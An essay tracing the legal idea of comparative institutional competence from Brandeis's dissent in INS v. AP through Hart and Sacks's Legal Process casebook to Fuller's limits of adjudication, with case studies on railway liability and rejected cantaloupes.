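# Which Institution Should Decide? Comparative Institutional Competence from the Legal Process School to Komesar, Vermeule and AI

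## Before 1946: how the question of who should decide arose

Comparative institutional competence is the study of which decision-maker should settle which kind of question, given how well each one's staff, information, procedures and incentives suit it to the task. The usual candidates are private parties, markets, legislatures, courts and government agencies. American lawyers worked out the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, mainly in public law, the law of government bodies and their powers. Later writers applied it to judges and regulators and, in recent years, to AI systems that take over decisions from people.

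### A quarrel over news

A lawsuit between two news agencies shows the problem well, because several institutions could have settled it. More than 800 of the roughly 2,500 daily papers in the United States belonged to the Associated Press (AP), which gathered news at their joint expense. The International News Service (INS), a commercial rival, supplied about 400 papers. INS staff bought early editions of AP papers, read the bulletins that AP members posted in public, and telegraphed some of the items to their own customers, sometimes without rewriting them. AP sued. Copyright covered a written article but not the news in it, so AP needed some other right. In *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that AP had a "quasi property" in news, which it could enforce against a competitor but not against the public, and that this right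 justified an order to stop the copying.

Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He argued that under existing law anyone could use facts once their discoverer had published them, and that INS had broken no contract and defrauded nobody. He still thought the injustice of the copying "obvious", and he did not object to judges making law. The common law, the body of rules that judges build up through their decisions, had often grown by analogy to meet new demands for justice. He thought this generally worked where the problem was simple and only private interests were at stake.

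News was different because the public had so much at stake. Foreign governments had barred INS from gathering war news in their countries and from using their cables, and 400 papers and their readers depended on INS. Those papers could not simply switch to AP, because AP's by-laws required a new member to win the votes of the directors or of four-fifths of all the members.

Brandeis then described how a legislature might respond to the same facts. It might leave the copying lawful if it thought any remedy would do more harm than the copying itself. It might let the injured agency recover money, perhaps at a fixed rate, but refuse it an injunction (a court order to stop). Or it might protect news fully, on condition that the agency supply every paper that applied, at reasonable rates and without discrimination. Congress had already considered a simple form of protection. A Senate bill of 1884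 would have given newspapers the sole right to their news for eight hours, but the committee that examined it recommended against it.

Brandeis concluded that a court could not choose sensibly among these designs. Courts were "ill-equipped to make the investigations" that should precede setting limits on such a right, and they were "powerless" to write the detailed regulations or set up the machinery to enforce them. He would therefore have refused to make a new rule, even though some remedy seemed proper.

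The gap in this argument is that Brandeis compared a court, with its actual limits, to a legislature that only *might* investigate. Congress had taken the matter up once, 34 years earlier, and had apparently not considered protecting news when it rewrote the copyright statute in 1909. If Congress continued to do nothing, a refusal by the Court would also settle the dispute, in favour of INS. One can say in Brandeis's defence that a badly drawn property right is hard to take back once businesses rely on it. But that is a claim about which mistake would do more harm, and he would have needed to defend it separately.

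### Four decision-makers, three questions

The two agencies could have made a deal before turning to Congress or a judge. Lawyers call this private ordering, in which people settle their own affairs through contracts, associations, custom and markets. AP was itself an example, an association with by-laws on who could join. INS might have bought AP's foreign news service, and Brandeis noted that the record did not rule out that it had tried. People in a trade know it better than any outsider does, but their agreements bind only those who consent, and a party with something scarce to sell can refuse.

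A court hears the disputes that people bring to it. The parties choose the evidence, the judges decide the case and give reasons, and the decision becomes a precedent that guides judges in later, similar cases. So a ruling about two companies can govern thousands of others who were not represented in the case.

A legislature can act before any dispute arises. Its members write general rules, called statutes, and can summon witnesses and commission inquiries first. They can also ignore a problem for decades. An agency is a body that a statute creates to oversee one field, such as railways or the sale of shares. Its officials investigate, write rules and often decide individual disputes, within the powers that the statute gives them.

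Arguments about these bodies tend to run three questions together:

- **Authority:** does the law give this body the power to decide?
- **Legitimacy:** do the people who must live with the decision have good reason to accept it from this body?
- **Competence:** is this body well placed to decide this kind of question well?

When Brandeis called courts "ill-equipped", he was making a point about competence, since judges could have tried to study the news trade but would probably have done it badly. In the next sentence he called them "powerless", which is a point about authority, because no court could have set up a permanent regulator of news agencies however much its judges knew. There was also a question of legitimacy, because the readers of the 400 papers stood to lose access to news through a right that nobody they had elected had voted for.

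The institution with the authority to decide may lack the knowledge to decide well. A legislature has the authority to fix a railway's liability for lost goods, even if its members know nothing about railways. A committee of railway managers would know a great deal about them but would have no authority and little claim on their customers' obedience. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made a point about authority in his separate opinion in *INS v. AP* when he wrote that property is "a creation of law" and does not arise merely because something has a value in exchange. AP's expense in gathering news could be a reason to create a right, but someone with the power to create one still had to decide whether to do so.

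### The New Deal and the case for experts

Holmes and Brandeis mostly told judges to leave social policy to legislatures. During the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform in the 1930s, Congress created new agencies and gave them wide powers, so the choice in practice was no longer just between courts and legislatures. For each statute, somebody had to work out what Congress should settle itself, what it should leave to officials, and how closely judges should check the result.

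According to Eskridge and Frickey's *The Making of The Legal Process* (1994), Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor who joined the Supreme Court in 1939, supplied the general idea by extending the older advice about courts and legislatures to the whole of government. He thought that each organ of government has some special competence, so good government depends on matching decisions to institutions and getting institutions to work together, as well as on finding the best policy. He organised his courses on public utilities and on the federal courts loosely around this idea.

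Frankfurter had argued for taking agencies seriously well before Roosevelt's election. His 1927 article *The Task of Administrative Law* treated their growth as a response to the demands of modern economic life, and looked to a professional civil service, fair procedure and public criticism to protect against abuse. James Landis, who had helped run two federal regulators, went further in *The Administrative Process* (1938). He argued that regulating an industry takes detailed knowledge of how it operates and the ability to change requirements as conditions change. Officials who work on one industry year after year can acquire that knowledge, whereas judges see the industry only when someone sues, and legislators have many other subjects to deal with.

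This argument relies on what agencies are designed to do, so its strength depends on whether they do it. Agencies may be poorly staffed, or their specialised officials may come to see the world as the industry sees it. By listing safeguards, Frankfurter in effect admitted that expertise needs them. Landis's comparison still improves on Brandeis's, because Landis gave reasons why one institution would learn things that the others would miss.

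### What public lawyers agreed on by 1941

Eskridge and Frickey, who edited the first published edition of the teaching materials that later made these ideas famous, reconstructed the background from private papers, course notes and interviews. By their account, American public law scholars had come to share three ideas by 1941, though they disagreed bitterly about much else.

The question of who should decide arose partly from the idea that law is policy. Earlier writers had treated legal decisions as deductions from fixed premises. By the 1930s most active scholars in the field held that people make law to serve social ends, so whoever makes or applies it should weigh advantages and disadvantages. This meant that judges should read a statute's words in light of its purpose.

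The question of institutional competence followed fairly naturally from the view that legal answers depend on consequences, because it then matters a good deal who can find out what those consequences will be. If each legal question had a single correct answer that could be deduced, it would hardly matter who did the deducing, provided they were careful.

Eskridge and Frickey connect the remaining idea, about legitimacy, with Nazi Germany. The Nazi government also used law as an instrument of policy, so American lawyers needed to say what made their own law different. Some pointed to principle and reason, others to open and democratic government. In 1940 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller combined the two answers, arguing that ideas can influence law only where a democratic constitution allows it, so openness helps make law reasonable.

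Fuller's link is the weakest part of the consensus, because open procedures may give good arguments a hearing without making them win. The consensus also left unresolved a tension between competence, which will often favour an unelected specialist, and democratic openness, which favours the elected generalist. Those who agreed were legal scholars, and the articles that Eskridge and Frickey cite come largely from law reviews, so they are weak evidence of what legislators or the agencies' opponents thought.

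### One warehouse fire, four ways of making law

Law teachers soon built courses around the consensus. At Wisconsin, Lloyd Garrison and Willard Hurst taught it through the history of legal remedies for industrial accidents. Abe Feller at Yale, Walter Gellhorn at Columbia and Henry Hart at Harvard, a former student of Frankfurter's, compiled *Materials on Legislation* for use at their three schools in 1941–42. Its opening chapter compared methods of lawmaking by following a single problem, a carrier's liability for goods in storage, from private practice through common law and statute to agency rule.

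The problem came from *Norway Plains Co. v. Boston & Maine Railroad*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in 1854. The company had sent two parcels by rail from Rochester, New Hampshire, to Boston. One arrived on Saturday, 2 November 1850, and railway staff put it in the depot warehouse. The other arrived late on Monday. The company's agent was at the station that day but learned that the second parcel was in a rear car he could not yet reach, according to Quimbee's student summary, *Norway Plains Co. v. Boston & Maine R.R*. That night the warehouse burned down with both parcels inside, through no fault of the railroad.

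Railroads and their customers had already settled most of the arrangements themselves. Railroads built depots with platforms and lockable warehouses, and kept uncollected goods there for a reasonable time without extra charge. Customers sent truckmen to fetch the goods. As far as the evidence showed, the two sides had not agreed on who would bear the loss in a fire. A contract could have put the risk on the railroad in return for a higher freight charge, or left it with the owner, who could then insure the goods.

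Common law filled the gap with two standards. A common carrier, a business that transports goods for the public, was in effect an insurer, liable for any loss in transit unless an act of God or a public enemy had caused it. A warehouse keeper was liable only for losses caused by its own carelessness. The same court had explained in *Thomas v. Boston & Providence Rail Road* (1845) that carriers' charges reflected their heavier liability. Since nobody blamed the railroad for the fire, its liability depended on when it stopped being a carrier and became a warehouse keeper.

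Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw found that moment by considering how railways work. A train, unlike a wagon, cannot bring goods to the customer's door. A loaded car standing on the line blocks the trains behind it, so staff must unload it quickly, whoever owns the goods. The freight charge pays for both the carriage and the short storage. Shaw concluded that the carrier's strict liability ended when the goods were out of the car and on the platform. He recommended this as a "plain, precise and practical rule", and under it the company lost the value of both parcels. The agent had come for the second parcel and left without it, but Shaw thought this immaterial, as the Massachusetts judges recalled in *Rice v. Hart* in 1875.

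The company's lawyers had proposed another rule, under which the railroad would remain liable as a carrier until it told the customer that the goods had arrived. Shaw replied that notifying each owner would be nearly impossible at the larger stations because so many parcels arrived there. He doubted that railroads usually gave such notice, but added that "perhaps we have not facts enough disclosed in this case" to form an opinion on the practice.

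That remark is the best evidence for the lesson the teachers drew. The parties had agreed on a statement of what happened to two parcels. They had no reason to survey how American railroads dealt with notice, and Shaw had no staff to do it. Yet his rule applied far beyond the parties. Two years later, in *Fitchburg & Worcester Railroad v. Hanna*, a railroad's lawyers argued for a similar rule on goods still waiting to leave, and the court restated Shaw's rule. Some judges elsewhere disagreed. The question was still unsettled in South Carolina in 1878, when the trial judge in *Spears v. Spartanburg, Union & Columbia Railroad* told the jury that a carrier remained liable until the customer had received notice and had a reasonable time to collect the goods.

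Legislators writing a **statute** on the same problem could ask railroads what notice would cost them, ask shippers how long collection usually took, and find out which side could insure more cheaply. They could also set a specific period, such as two days of full liability after arrival, which a judge would struggle to derive from earlier cases. **An agency rule** could be more detailed still, with one period for fruit and another for machinery, and officials could revise both when the figures on losses came in.

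In a January 1941 letter to his co-authors, quoted by Eskridge and Frickey, Gellhorn wrote that the exercise revealed "the lack of adaptation of judicial machinery" for learning the social and economic facts on which policy depends. A legislature, by contrast, could hold investigations, appoint commissions, delegate to agencies and choose from a larger "arsenal of sanctions".

The exercise supports the claim about machinery, but comparing methods cannot show whether the later rules were better than Shaw's. That would take evidence on freight charges, losses and disputes under each rule. Shaw's rule was at least clear, and railroads and shippers who disliked it could contract around it if they had the bargaining power.

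### Hart's complaint against Shaw

The war ended the joint project. Hart left in 1942 for the Office of Price Administration, which controlled wartime prices, and there he watched officials make general plans while handling a large number of individual cases. When he taught legislation again in 1946, he kept *Norway Plains* but criticized Shaw much more harshly.

Gellhorn had worried about what a court can find out, but Hart objected to how Shaw had reasoned. Hart told his class that Shaw had made "a judgment as to what would be a good rule" when he should have worked from basic principle. Hart accepted that the judges had to make some law in this case, since no existing rule clearly covered it. But he thought a court must develop its answer from authoritative starting points, such as statutes and earlier decisions, and may not simply weigh what would be best for society. In his view, that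 freer kind of judgment belonged to bodies that could gather the information it required. Hart and his colleague Albert Sacks later built this view of judging, which they called reasoned elaboration, into a full scheme for dividing up legal work.

The complaint is only partly fair to Shaw. He openly argued from convenience, but he also compared railways with ships, whose duty ended at the usual wharf under an older English case, and cited two decisions on goods in a carrier's warehouse to show that his principle was "not new". His own court's ruling in *Thomas* pointed the same way. A defender could call this exactly the reasoned development Hart wanted, with some practical sense about how a loaded car affects the trains behind it. Hart's distinction works only if judges can tell whether they are extending a principle or choosing a policy, and Shaw was doing both in *Norway Plains*, the case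 Hart used to teach the distinction.

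## 1946–1958: Hart and Sacks's division of legal work

Hart's complaint about Shaw implied that judges may make law only by developing what is already there. Someone else would then have to do the rest of the lawmaking, and Hart needed a reason to expect that they would do it better. He worked on an answer in his postwar legislation course, where Sacks was a student. A classmate told Eskridge and Frickey that Hart opened the 1948 course by asking Sacks for his idea of law.

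Between 1955 and 1958, Hart and Sacks produced four versions of a casebook, *The Legal Process: Basic Problems in the Making and Application of Law*. They signed a publishing contract in 1956 but never delivered a manuscript, and readers copied the 1958 "tentative edition" for decades until it was published in 1994. The casebook was influential even before publication. Sebok (1996), in *Reading The Legal Process*, reports that Harvard taught the course for thirty years and that five of the justices then on the Supreme Court had used the materials there.

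The book has seven chapters and 55 problems, in which the student drafts a lease, advises a legislator or, most often, decides a case. The theory comes out piecemeal. Wellman, in *Dworkin and the Legal Process Tradition*, finds that Hart and Sacks neither state their views on law and judging systematically nor defend them rigorously. The tidiest account of the scheme is by a critic, Duncan Kennedy, who wrote *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* in 1970 as a third-year law student at Yale and published it in 2022. He imagines a planner who sets up legal institutions from scratch with Hart and Sacks's aims in mind. The planner, the label "free adaptation" and the numbered arguments below are Kennedy's, while the aims, the pyramid and the term "reasoned elaboration" come from Hart and Sacks.

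### What law is for

Hart told his students that law is the whole set of processes by which a society orders itself to pursue ends it accepts as valid. He thought the aim was to increase the total stock of goods so that everyone's share could grow, rather than to divide a fixed stock. In *The Legal Process*, he and Sacks stated the aim more formally as maximising the total satisfaction of valid human wants, counting each person equally, and dividing the result fairly.

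A lot depends on which wants are "valid". A burglar wants other people's silver, but nobody designing a legal system would try to satisfy him. Someone has to decide which wants count, and if the test is what society accepts, the decision will come from the same institutions Hart and Sacks were trying to arrange.

Hart also taught his students to ask of any legal arrangement what its objective is, whether that objective is socially acceptable, which means would achieve it fairly and efficiently, and whether the cost is reasonable given the value of the objective and the alternatives. These questions also apply to the choice of decision-maker, since a lawsuit is an expensive way to settle something that two merchants could have settled by telegram.

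The scheme also requires people to abide by decisions they dislike. Under Hart and Sacks's principle of institutional settlement, a decision made through a duly established procedure binds everyone until another such procedure changes it.

Hart and Sacks were optimistic about these procedures. They argued that American constitutions distribute power in a way that keeps up steady pressure towards the general welfare, and that even vested interests and institutional inertia work in its favour. But when they wrote this, Southern states still kept many Black citizens from voting, so institutions there were under less pressure to serve them than to serve others. This matters because the case for leaving each institution to its own work assumes that something holds it accountable.

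### Private ordering and the great pyramid

Hart and Sacks define law as general arrangements that direct people's conduct and claim acceptance from everyone in the society. An owner's decision to rent out her house at a certain price is too specific to be law, though it gets its legal force from the general rules about leases. But the definition does not mention courts or a sovereign, so private people can make law as well as officials.

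This puts private ordering inside the legal system and makes it the largest part. Hart and Sacks pictured the system as "The Great Pyramid of Legal Order". From the base upwards, in Sebok's summary, it contains:

1. billions of everyday events in which people make private arrangements, keep to them and obey public laws;
2. cases in which someone claims a violation but does nothing about it;
3. disputes that the parties settle privately, through agreement, arbitration or a private association;
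4. cases that someone files in a court or similar tribunal and the parties then settle;
5. cases that end in a final judgment without a contest, for example because the defendant pleads guilty;
6. cases that the parties fight out in court;
7. cases that go on to a reviewing tribunal.

Law students mostly read decisions from the top level, where there is the least activity. Those decisions matter mainly because of their effect on the lower levels, where people consider what a court would do when they write contracts and settle claims.

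Officials act where private ordering fails. Two parties may be unable to agree on what the law requires of them. Private dealings may put the wrong price on an action, as when a factory's smoke costs the neighbours more than it costs the owner, and a tax or penalty can then correct the price. Existing rules may also no longer suit current conditions. Because most ordering is private, Kennedy's planner can design official institutions that mainly wait for problems to reach them.

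Hart and Sacks thought that adjudication, the decision of disputes by a judge or someone acting like one, should not ordinarily settle what counts as a satisfactory exchange. That question should stay with the parties even if one of them wants a ruling. Traders gain from a deal because they value the same goods differently. A court can enforce the rules of the market, but it has no good method for deciding what a melon should cost.

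### Reasoned elaboration and free adaptation

Once a question reaches officials, they should first ask what the parties disagree about. If both parties accept the existing law but disagree about how it applies to them, the dispute calls for reasoned elaboration, in which the decision-maker works out what existing law and its purposes imply. If one side thinks the law itself serves people badly, the dispute calls for free adaptation, in which the decision-maker may consider anything relevant to human welfare and change the law accordingly.

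Decision-makers make law both when they elaborate it and when they adapt it, and in both cases the ultimate aim is to satisfy as many valid wants as possible. Someone elaborating the law must take existing statutes, precedents and principles as premises and fill the gaps between them, while someone adapting it may add new premises or discard old ones.

How much elaboration a case needs depends partly on how the law is written. Hart and Sacks used "rule" narrowly, for a direction that one can apply simply by finding out what happened. A 30-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive reasonably is a standard, which leaves more to work out. They claimed that every rule and standard has at least a policy behind it, and usually a principle, and that a judge in doubt must consult them. If the purpose of the rule or standard is also unclear, the judge should choose the reading that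 best fits the more general principles of the law.

Suppose an heir murders the person whose property he stands to inherit. The inheritance statute, read alone, gives him the estate. A judge using reasoned elaboration would read the statute to fit the broader principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. The judge must also treat like cases alike. One of the book's examples is a speed statute for "motor vehicles". A judge who applies it to a motorcycle but not to a motorcycle with a side-car has made a mistake in reasoning.

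Kennedy derives the design of an institution from each function:

| | Reasoned elaboration | Free adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dispute | Individual interests and past conduct | Group interests and future conduct |
| Common ground | Most of the law and the values behind it | Possibly very little |
| Information needed | What happened in one incident | What people want, and how strongly |
| Number of decision-makers | Few | Many |
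| Written reasons | Expected | Unreasonable to demand |
| Pace | Quick and final answers to many disputes | Occasional changes, with more tolerance of uncertainty |
| Suitable institution | A court | A legislature |

Most of the court column follows from the idea that questions about existing law have better and worse answers. The parties feel entitled to the right one, and the method supplies standards for criticising a wrong one. Applying the method takes specialised skill and a sense of how the whole body of law fits together, so the planner wants a few experts, with nobody giving them orders and no bargaining over the result. These disputes are very common, so most have to end quickly. A higher court reviewing a decision uses the same method again, which it can do only if the first judge has written down the reasoning.

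Hart and Sacks wrote that a judge who announces only a "naked conclusion", without giving reasons, doesn't tell the losing party why it lost and makes it harder to convince that party that the decision is just. An appeal court would have to redo the whole decision to find an error. The ruling also gives other people no help in planning their affairs.

Hart and Sacks applied the same thinking to the division of work inside a trial. In one problem, a defendant admits running a certain game but denies that it was a lottery. One lawyer wants the judge to tell the jury to convict if they believe he ran a "lottery". The other wants the judge to list the features of the game and tell the jury to convict if they believe his game had them. Sebok infers from Hart and Sacks's discussion that they disliked the first instruction. It would let the jury decide what "lottery" means without explaining their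 view. Under the second, the judge decides what the word means and the jury decides what happened.

Free adaptation has no comparable method. Reasonable people can disagree fundamentally about whether farmers deserve more protection against merchants, so within broad limits it makes little sense to call any answer right or wrong. The losers can still demand a fair hearing. The institution needs many members because it has many interests to hear from, and its members need a talent for compromise because people have to live with the new law. Members may vote for the same bill for different reasons, so it would be odd to require a single written justification from them. Such a body is too slow for everyday disputes, which the courts handle instead.

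The two halves are not fully consistent. Hart and Sacks wanted judges to read statutes as the work of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". If a statute is a compromise between groups with opposed aims, a judge looking for its purpose may find two that conflict.

### Three arguments for keeping the work apart

Two functions do not necessarily require two institutions. Kennedy finds three arguments for the separation in Hart and Sacks's materials, and calls the first the least compelling. It is that a dispute can mix doubt about what the law means with a challenge to the law, but in practice most disputes are mainly one or the other, so it is convenient to send the two kinds to different institutions. This argument does not settle what to do with a mixed case.

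A stronger argument is that the two functions require different skills. The way an institution recruits people, gathers information and enforces its decisions will suit one function and hamper the other. *Norway Plains* had shown that a court can learn little about an industry from a dispute over one load of goods, and a legislature of several hundred members would be bad at deciding the facts of a single case. On this view, courts and legislatures should stick to what, in Hart and Sacks's phrase, "they are good for".

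There may still be exceptions. A judge may know what the legislature would do if asked, or may see that the legislature no longer functions properly. Some judges would also make good legislators. Why should judges defer to the legislature in these cases?

The third argument is an answer to this, and it applies even to an institution that could do another's work well. Society controls judges and legislators in different ways, and each set of controls works only for the job it was designed for. A judge who once chaired a legislative committee on farm trade might know more about melons than any current legislator. The argument from control gives her a reason not to write a new policy for the trade, though the argument from skill does not. Her colleagues can criticise her legal reasoning, because they share a method, but they have no professional standard for how much protection growers deserve.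 Voters may have views on that, but they cannot vote her out.

The same goes for a former judge who now sits in the legislature. He may have the expertise to decide an individual dispute, but he has to face re-election by voters who may have preferred the other side. Hart and Sacks held that adjudicators should not be politically accountable to anyone for a particular decision.

Hart and Sacks argued for separating the work of courts and legislatures almost entirely on grounds of effectiveness, with surprisingly little appeal to democracy. They concluded that each institution must refuse the other's work. As Kennedy points out, one could also defend the separation by saying that elected officials should have ultimate control over the law. But that argument is less strict, because it would allow courts to behave exactly like legislatures, provided the legislature could always overrule them.

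### Controls on judges and legislators

Hart and Sacks divided the means of keeping officials responsible into "affirmative" and "negative". Kennedy thinks it more precise to distinguish norms, which officials internalize, from institutional checks, which others impose on them.

Hart and Sacks often appealed to a general norm of fair dealing, but their account depends more on professional norms. A profession has an ideal of service and an organised body of colleagues who criticise each other's work by shared criteria, and its members have enough independence to follow their own judgment. Professional norms suit judges well because judges decide alone or in small groups and publish their reasons, so colleagues and academics can see who made a mistake and where. Even a court's limited ability to gather general information helps, because it keeps the permissible premises few enough for critics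 to judge how the court has used them.

The checks include election, veto, review, the power to replace officials and the power to decide a matter again. Elections suit legislators because most of their job is being sensitive to what people want. Professional criticism would work much less well, because legislators share no method for reaching correct answers and it is hard to hold any one member responsible for a compromise among hundreds.

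Some outside check on judges is useful because they may become isolated from the public, or a cynic may learn the professional skills without absorbing the ideals. The legislature can change the law that judges have made, and the executive appoints the judges. Heavier checks might do harm, because a political body that overruled judges case by case would make the law inconsistent and teach judges to please it.

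The legislature's power to overrule courts also weakens the third argument somewhat. If legislators can reverse a judge's reading of a statute, they can usually reverse a policy she has invented, so the policy remains under some control. But legislators have little time, and the people who benefit from the policy will try to stop them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often legislatures actually correct courts, which is an empirical question that reasoning about institutional design can't settle.

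### Where agencies fit

An agency does not fit clearly in either column of the table, because it both writes general rules and decides individual claims. Hart and Sacks gave the executive branch and its agencies their own chapter, between the chapters on legislation and on how courts interpret statutes, but they did not give agencies a third function of equal rank.

Kennedy's account includes a subsidiary function of developing facts and technical knowledge to reduce the uncertainty under which others elaborate or adapt the law. Landis had praised agencies for this kind of work. But an agency that both knows the facts and has the power to decide does much more than assist others.

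The argument from skill partly supports such a combination, since officials who handle hundreds of claims learn things that help them write rules. The argument from control is harder to satisfy. Voters do not elect the officials, who may also have to take orders from superiors, whereas Kennedy's planner wants to keep reasoned elaboration out of a bureaucratic chain of command. Outside control has to come from both courts that review the officials' decisions and a legislature that can change their statute.

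Sebok finds a different solution in the book, arguing that Hart and Sacks wanted all lawmakers, including agencies, to adopt the forms of adjudication as far as they could. Their remark that an administrative order without findings or reasons is hard to review lends this some support. In his view, an agency earns trust by explaining its decisions as a judge would. This works well for individual claims but less well for rules that trade one group's interests against another's, where, by Hart and Sacks's account, there may be no correct answer to explain.

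### The spoiled cantaloupes

The book's opening problem concerns a carload of rotten melons and centres on an agency. Judge Mahoney (1948) set out the facts for the First Circuit, a federal appeal court, in *L. Gillarde Co. v. Joseph Martinelli & Co.* In June 1943 the L. Gillarde Company of Chicago sold a carload of cantaloupes to Joseph Martinelli & Co. of Springfield, Massachusetts, for $1,843.25. A federal inspector had graded them U.S. No. 1 at the shipping point in Yuma, Arizona. They reached Springfield on 3 July. Two days later, after the holiday, Martinelli telegraphed that it was rejecting them, and on 6 July another inspector found that about 85% had decayed, mostly from Cladosporium rot. Gillarde refused to take the melons back, and the railroad sold them for $300.

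The two firms had already settled a good deal by **contract**. They had agreed on the price, the grade and the term "rolling acceptance final". "Rolling acceptance" meant that the buyer accepted the melons while they were in transit and could not reject them on arrival. If the melons had been unfit to travel when shipped, the buyer could only sue for damages. "Final" removed even that claim, though the buyer could still complain if the melons were not of the promised grade.

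These were sensible questions for the firms to settle themselves. They could adjust the price for the risk, and a buyer who wanted the right to reject could have bargained for it. The danger was that one side might not understand such a compressed phrase, but Martinelli was a licensed dealer.

The phrase worked because of trade usage. Dealers made contracts by telegram, and a few familiar words saved them from spelling out every risk. The Department of Agriculture's regulations defined the common terms, but those definitions applied only where the parties had not defined a term differently. This is close to Hart and Sacks's ideal, in which private parties arrange their own affairs and officials make those arrangements more reliable.

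**Congress** had dealt with a conflict between sellers and buyers of fresh produce. Sellers were often far from the buyer, who could reject a shipment and leave them with goods losing value every day. The Perishable Agricultural Commodities Act of 1930 made it unlawful for a dealer to reject produce "without reasonable cause". An injured seller could sue in court or complain to the Secretary of Agriculture, who could order the dealer to pay. How far to protect distant sellers is a question of free adaptation, and a legislature was well suited to answer it. Congress could hardly have foreseen every kind of rejection, so it also made sense to set a standard and let the Department work out the details.

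The Massachusetts legislature had enacted the Uniform Sales Act, which allowed a buyer to reject goods if the seller had broken a warranty. The Act let the parties agree otherwise, so it supplied terms for those who had not chosen their own.

In 1946 the **Department** decided that Martinelli had no right to reject the melons. Meanwhile someone acting for Gillarde had settled a claim against the railroad, since the melons had not travelled under normal conditions. That settlement, which belongs on the third level of the pyramid, brought in $703.80 after costs. The Secretary subtracted this from the price and ordered Martinelli to pay the remaining $1,139.45, with interest. The Department knew the trade's vocabulary and was well placed to say what the phrase meant, but almost three years passed between the first complaint and the order.

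The statute gave the losing side a new trial in a federal district court, where the Secretary's findings counted as evidence but did not bind the judge. An expert witness for the buyer testified that Cladosporium rot starts in the field and is invisible while melons are still hard. He concluded that infected melons were never U.S. No. 1, regardless of what the inspector in Yuma had written. Nobody contradicted him, and Judge Healey agreed in *Joseph Martinelli & Co. v. L. Gillarde Co.* (1947).

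The court determined what was wrong with the melons, which the inspector had been unable to do by looking at them. A trial is good at answering that question about a particular shipment, although this one was not much of a test because only one side presented expert evidence. Healey then held that the Sales Act entitled Martinelli to reject the melons, and overruled the Secretary's order.

The **appeal court** reversed him in May 1948. Its opinion shows how reasoned elaboration can fill a small gap. The regulations defined "rolling acceptance" and "f.o.b. acceptance final" but not "rolling acceptance final". Mahoney reasoned by analogy from the defined terms, checked the answer against a long line of the Department's decisions, and concluded that the buyer could not reject. The Sales Act did not help Martinelli, because the parties had agreed otherwise. A court was well suited to this question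 because the judges only had to fit together existing materials.

But Mahoney also ruled that Martinelli could reduce its debt by the difference in value between the melons it had bought and those it had received. The Department believed that a buyer who wrongly rejected a shipment lost this right. Mahoney saw no reason why a buyer's mistake about one remedy should deprive it of another, so long as it paid for any loss that the rejection itself had caused.

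The United States, which had taken no part in the case until then, supported Gillarde's request for a rehearing. Its lawyers argued that dealers would have little to fear from rejecting goods wrongly if they could still claim damages afterwards. They added that the Department had applied its stricter reading for more than ten years and the trade had operated under it. In his second opinion, in July, Mahoney changed his position and accepted the Department's reading. He called it "possible and reasonable", though not the best one, and thought the court should not substitute its own. This is deference, which means accepting another decision-maker's answer, within some range, even when one would have answered differently. Martinelli therefore lost its claim for damages, although the district court had found that the melons were not of the grade it had bought.

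The Department was better placed than the court to settle this last point. The judges had read some briefs about a single carload, while the Department administered the statute and knew the abuses that Congress had wanted to stop. How much deterrence the produce trade needs depends on the future conduct of many dealers, and a lawsuit between two firms is a poor way to assess that. Changing the rule after ten years would also have upset contracts that other dealers had made in reliance on it.

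The comparison with Congress is less favourable. Forfeiting a good claim for damages is a harsh penalty for a buyer, and the Department imposed it by interpreting its own regulation. On Hart and Sacks's scheme, a choice of that kind between buyers and sellers looks more like free adaptation, so elected legislators arguably should make it, or the Department should at least put it in a published rule after hearing from both sides. Mahoney also did not test the factual claim behind the penalty. His second opinion contains no figures on how often dealers wrongly rejected produce, or on whether the threat of losing their damages deterred them.

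## 1957–1978: the search for limits on what courts decide

Hart and Sacks told judges to send some questions elsewhere, but Mahoney saw that the melon penalty was one of them only after government lawyers had argued the point. To apply the scheme reliably, a judge needs a test for identifying these questions. Summers (1963), in *Justiciability*, asked which disputes are "peculiarly suited" to settlement by a court. He was commenting on an essay by Geoffrey Marshall, which he read as a defence of letting the English legislature decide. That would spare judges the task, but American judges could not easily wait for a legislature to act, because new social problems tend to reach the courts first, as Hart and Sacks observed in a passage that Kennedy quotes.

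### Fuller's test

Lon Fuller worked on a test for the limits of adjudication at Harvard while Hart and Sacks were writing their casebook. *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defines adjudication by how the people affected take part in the decision. Traders bargain and citizens vote, whereas the parties to a case present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must consider them. Fuller circulated a first version in 1957, and the published text follows a revision he made for his students in 1961.

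Fuller did not start from the office of judge, because some people called judges do not adjudicate. The judge at a livestock fair has to be impartial, but a farmer has no right to argue the merits of his cow. Elections involve plenty of argument, but the law guarantees a campaigner only her vote, and voters do not have to listen to her. Fuller remarked that a voter who falls asleep in front of the television does not deserve the same blame as a judge who sleeps through counsel's arguments.

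This guarantee puts a special burden on the judge, who is asked to defend decisions on general grounds. A farmer who trades extra potatoes for onions can defend the trade by saying it was good for both sides, and he would not know what it meant to defend it on general grounds. Judges are asked to do so because a hearing is a farce if the decision need not respond to the arguments. The parties therefore need some principle to argue from.

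Fuller's test follows from this definition. He decides whether a task suits adjudication by asking whether the parties' proofs and arguments would still be meaningful if a judge took it on.

Fuller thought courts were poorly suited to polycentric problems, whose parts are so linked that settling one changes all the others. He took the idea from Michael Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty*. One of his examples was the will of a wealthy New Yorker named Timken, who left a mixed collection of paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which paintings should go where. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Its lawyer can't make a sensible case for the Cézanne without knowing where the other pictures are going, and the Metropolitan's lawyer has no definite claim to answer. Fuller expected a judge to give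 up and mediate, or to let one museum divide the collection and the other choose its half. A lawyer for one of the museums told the court that the two museums were good friends and would work it out.

The difficulty in that case did not come from the number of parties, since there were only two. Fuller's other main example combines the same difficulty with many parties. In it, a socialist government asks courts to set all wages and prices. Fuller thought that courts would be too slow, but that this was the lesser problem. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and those changes have further effects. A rise of three cents a pound might affect different people than a rise of four cents, so the court would have to know what price it would set before it could tell whom to hear.

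Fuller compared this to a spider's web. Doubling the pull on one strand will probably not just double the tension in the others, because a weaker strand may snap and shift the load.

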